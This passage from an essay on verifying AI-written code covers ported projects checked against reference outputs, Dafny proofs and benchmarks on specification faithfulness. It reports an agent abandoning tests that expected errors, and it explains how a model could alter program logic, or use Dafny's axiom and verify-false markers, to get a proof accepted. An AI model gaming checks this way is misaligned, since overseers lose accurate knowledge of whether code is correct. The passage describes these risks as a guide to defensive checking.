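In *Porting MiniJinja to Go With an Agent* (2026), Ronacher describes using recorded results to check a port of MiniJinja, which fills web page templates with data, from Rust to Go. The Rust version already had a collection of inputs with saved outputs, and the agent built tools to check the Go version against them. Ronacher spent about 45 minutes on the port himself and left the agent alone overnight for the last seven hours. Before that, he had to correct it several times. The agent gave up on all the tests that expected an error, because Go's error messages couldn't match Rust's exactly, so he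 had it accept similar messages. It also proposed changing how the program escapes HTML, the step that keeps text typed by a user from running as code on the page. Ronacher wrote his account the day after the port, too early to know which defects had got through. The saved outputs also covered only the saved inputs, whereas Kling could run both versions on any input.

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes the port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside the browser, from 535,496 lines of Zig. Bun's developers checked the port with the existing test suite rather than by comparing live output. The suite is written in TypeScript, so it works with either version. Up to 64 Claude agents worked at once, and other Claude agents compared the Rust code with the Zig original. Sumner merged the port after every test passed on six platforms, with more than a million individual checks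 on Linux and no tests skipped or deleted. Bun belongs to Anthropic, which sells the model he used, but he is frank about the mistakes.

The 19 known regressions have all been fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In one case, a line that checked a condition also added a file to a list that the development server needed. Zig always runs such a check, but Rust leaves the equivalent out of release builds, so the file was never added and live updates broke in some projects. Debug builds worked, so only a comparison that used the release build could have found this fault.

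Another regression affected text files with an odd number of bytes in an encoding that uses two bytes per unit. The Rust version crashed on these files, while the Zig version had ignored the last byte. Running both versions on random files would probably have exposed this quickly. A third regression came from a placeholder number that an agent had left in the code, which cut the number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272. Only very large projects reached that limit, so random inputs would have helped little. The lower limit also exposed an old counting error that the agents had copied from the Zig code.

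More defects may have come from the port. Sumner's release notes for *Bun v1.4.1* (September 2026) label more than a dozen of the fixed bugs as regressions in version 1.4.0, the first stable release in Rust. One regression made network requests with a timeout of four seconds or less end too early. But according to Bun, version 1.4 also brought many new features and over 2,900 other fixes, so the regressions can't all be attributed to the port.

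Nineteen regressions is still a small number for a program of this size. Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year for the same work, and they would have made mistakes too. The result also supports using a reference program more directly when one exists, since Bun's tests covered only what its developers had thought to test.

Differential testing can't detect a fault that both programs share. If the shop's old code contains the mistake `total > 100`, a port that copies it passes and a port that corrects it fails. Improvements also show up as differences. Bun's Rust version used less memory for nested data, so it could read a file that a test expected it to reject.

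A new feature has no old version to compare with, but a simple, slow program can sometimes serve as the reference. The shop's function for finding duplicate orders was far too slow for a million orders, but it is fast enough to check a quicker replacement on 1,000. A reference program for the discount would be as long as the code it checks and just as easy to get wrong.

### Formal verification

Formal verification aims to prove that code meets its specification for every allowed input, not just the ones somebody tries. The developer writes the specification in a precise language, usually with preconditions, which must be true when a function starts, and postconditions, which must be true when it ends. A program called a verifier turns the code and specification into logical formulas and tries to prove them. If the code has loops, the verifier usually also needs invariants, which are conditions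 that hold on every pass through a loop.

Here is the faulty discount function in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Amounts are in cents:

```
method AmountDue(total: int) returns (due: int)
  requires total >= 0
  ensures total >= 10000 ==> due == total - total / 10
  ensures total < 10000 ==> due == total
{
  if total > 10000 { due := total - total / 10; }
  else { due := total; }
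}
```

The `requires` line is the precondition and the `ensures` lines are the postconditions. Dafny rejects this program because a total of 10,000 cents produces 10,000 instead of the specified 9,000, and nobody had to think of testing that amount. With `>=` in the code, the proof succeeds for every total from zero up. The specification also settles how to round the discount, which the shop's sentence left open. For an order of 100.05 euros, `total / 10` rounds the 10% discount down to a whole cent, so the customer pays 90.05 euros.

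Models have become good at writing provably correct code when they are given the specification. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, collected 12,504 formal specifications and had models write code and prove that it meets them. The success rate was 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus, a verifier for Rust, and 27% in Lean, a language for both programs and mathematical proofs. The tasks differed between languages, so the gaps don't directly measure how hard each language is. On pure Dafny verification, the best success rate rose from 68% to 96% in a year.

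A model that writes a proof could also make its job easier by changing the program. *DafnyPro* (Banerjee, Bouissou and Zetzsche, 2026) therefore adds a check that blocks edits to the program's logic, much as a team can lock its test files. With this check and other aids for finding proofs, Claude Sonnet 3.5, an old model, scored 86% on a benchmark of Dafny programs.

Models succeed much less often when they have to write the specification, code and proof from a description in ordinary language. VeriContest, a benchmark of programming-contest problems in Rust, checks all three together. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) cites a success rate of 5.5% for GPT-5.5 on one part of the benchmark, and reports 7.8% for its own system of seven cooperating agents running on Claude Opus 4.7. These problems are harder than many of the tasks in the vericoding benchmark, so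 having to write the specification explains only part of the drop.

Proofs also take effort away from other work. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) identifies the effort of writing specifications as the main limit on adoption, and *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026) keeps a human supervisor in its workflow. On the contest problems, Vempaty and colleagues' system produced a fully verified program in only 22% of attempts. Most results come from small programs. *From Natural Language to Verified Code* (2026) notes that earlier Dafny benchmarks used textbook tasks averaging 19 lines of code.

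### What a proof leaves out

A verifier can prove only what the specification states. In an example from Vempaty and colleagues, a function should return the largest number in a list, but the specification requires only that the result is not negative. A function that always returns 0 can be proved to meet that specification, even though it returns 0 instead of 7 for the list [5, 3, 7].

The specification can even be missing. Vempaty and colleagues rebuilt a 2025 system that has a model write Dafny code and then translates it into Python. On the HumanEval exercises, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of the accepted ones had no postcondition, meaning no statement of what they should return. Dafny had proved only that these programs would finish and avoid certain errors. The model probably copied this from the example in the system's prompt, which had no postcondition either.

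Only 1.9% of the accepted programs had a postcondition that used a definition from a separate specification. This figure understates quality, since a postcondition written beside the code can be just as meaningful. Even so, "99.1% verified" is very different from "99.1% proved correct".

The researchers' own system requires every part it verifies to include a link to such a definition. Even so, 11.5% of its fully verified programs for one set of Rust exercises and 14.8% of those for the contest problems failed hidden tests. An incomplete specification could explain many of these failures. Others could come from the translation from Dafny into Rust, the code that connects the program to the tests, or the tests themselves. The experiment doesn't separate these causes.

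Those possible causes are also assumptions behind every such proof. The team has to trust the verifier, the translator and any statement the verifier accepts without proof. Dafny has an `{:axiom}` marker for such statements and a `{:verify false}` marker that turns off checking for part of a program. An agent whose goal is to get the verifier to accept the code could use either one, much as it might mark a failing test to be skipped. A text search finds both markers.

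A proof also assumes that its preconditions hold, and the proof of `AmountDue` requires a total of zero or more. If the shop translates the function into Python and calls it from an unverified checkout page, nothing prevents the page from passing a negative total, perhaps because an attacker ordered a negative quantity. The proof doesn't cover the rest of the system either. A voucher function can be provably correct for one order at a time and still let two simultaneous orders use the same voucher. A specification of results wouldn't have covered the lock contention that stopped Microsoft's servers, because the failure was in how the program used the machine.

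### Who writes the specification

A model that writes both the code and the specification can misread the task in both, just as it can copy a mistake into a test. Wang, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026), using 500 correct and 903 faulty C programs that people had written for programming contests. Three models wrote specifications from the task description and the code, without being told whether the code was correct. If a specification is faithful to the task, the proof should fail for a faulty program.

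The researchers could classify GPT-5.5's specifications as faithful for only 26% of the faulty programs, barely more than the 25% for the much smaller GPT-5.4-mini. But many of GPT-5.5's specifications were too complex to classify, so its true rate could be higher. The researchers also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, which probably made the results worse.

The verifier accepted a faulty program with 185 of the 1,730 grammatically valid specifications. In 111 of those cases the specification had followed the faulty code, and in the other 74 it was too weak to exclude the fault. The models had been given the correct requirement, as in the Luxembourg experiments on tests, but the code still misled them.

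One example suggests why the code has so much influence. The task was to count the cells in a growing diamond pattern, and a correct program used the formula 2*n*(*n* − 1) + 1. Given only the code, GPT-5.5 put the same formula in the specification, and the proof succeeded at once. Given the task description as well, it defined each diamond by adding cells to the previous one, as the description did. This definition was arguably more faithful to the task, but the verifier couldn't prove that it agreed with the formula. A loop that keeps revising the specification until the proof succeeds is therefore more likely to end with one that copies the code.

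A successful proof is still useful evidence. When GPT-5.5 wrote specifications from the description and the code, the verifier found a proof for 25.2% of the correct programs and 3.7% of the faulty ones. On the easy task from the earlier calculation, where 70 of 100 attempts are correct, the verifier would accept about 18 correct programs and one faulty one. About 6% of accepted programs would be faulty, compared with 18% for tests that reject half of all faults, but the verifier would reject 52 correct programs. On the hard task, with 10 correct attempts in 100, about 57% of accepted programs would be faulty. Because people wrote these faulty programs, the figures don't include cases where a model misreads a task and repeats the mistake in the specification.

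Researchers have begun to score specifications separately from proofs. *Spec-Harness* (2026) measures how much of a program's behaviour a specification captures, and *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (2026) checks whether the specification covers the requirement and whether the code meets it. Comparing a model's specification with a trusted one by formal proof would be more rigorous, but *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* points out that such proofs rarely succeed for anything complicated.

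Checking a specification against concrete examples takes less work. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 wrote specifications for 110 Dafny programs, and the verifier also checked those specifications against tests. The tests caught some attempts that had a valid proof but a postcondition that allowed wrong results. Four of the final specifications were still too strict or too loose in edge cases. After the researchers added examples that the verifier should reject, the model corrected all four.

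The shop could do the same with two examples. A good specification must accept a price of 90 euros for a 100-euro order and reject a price of 100 euros. The postcondition `due <= total` accepts both, so it is too weak, and the shop's owner can see this without reading the code or the proof. The examples have to come from someone who knows the discount rule, since a model that has misread it would accept 100 and reject 90.
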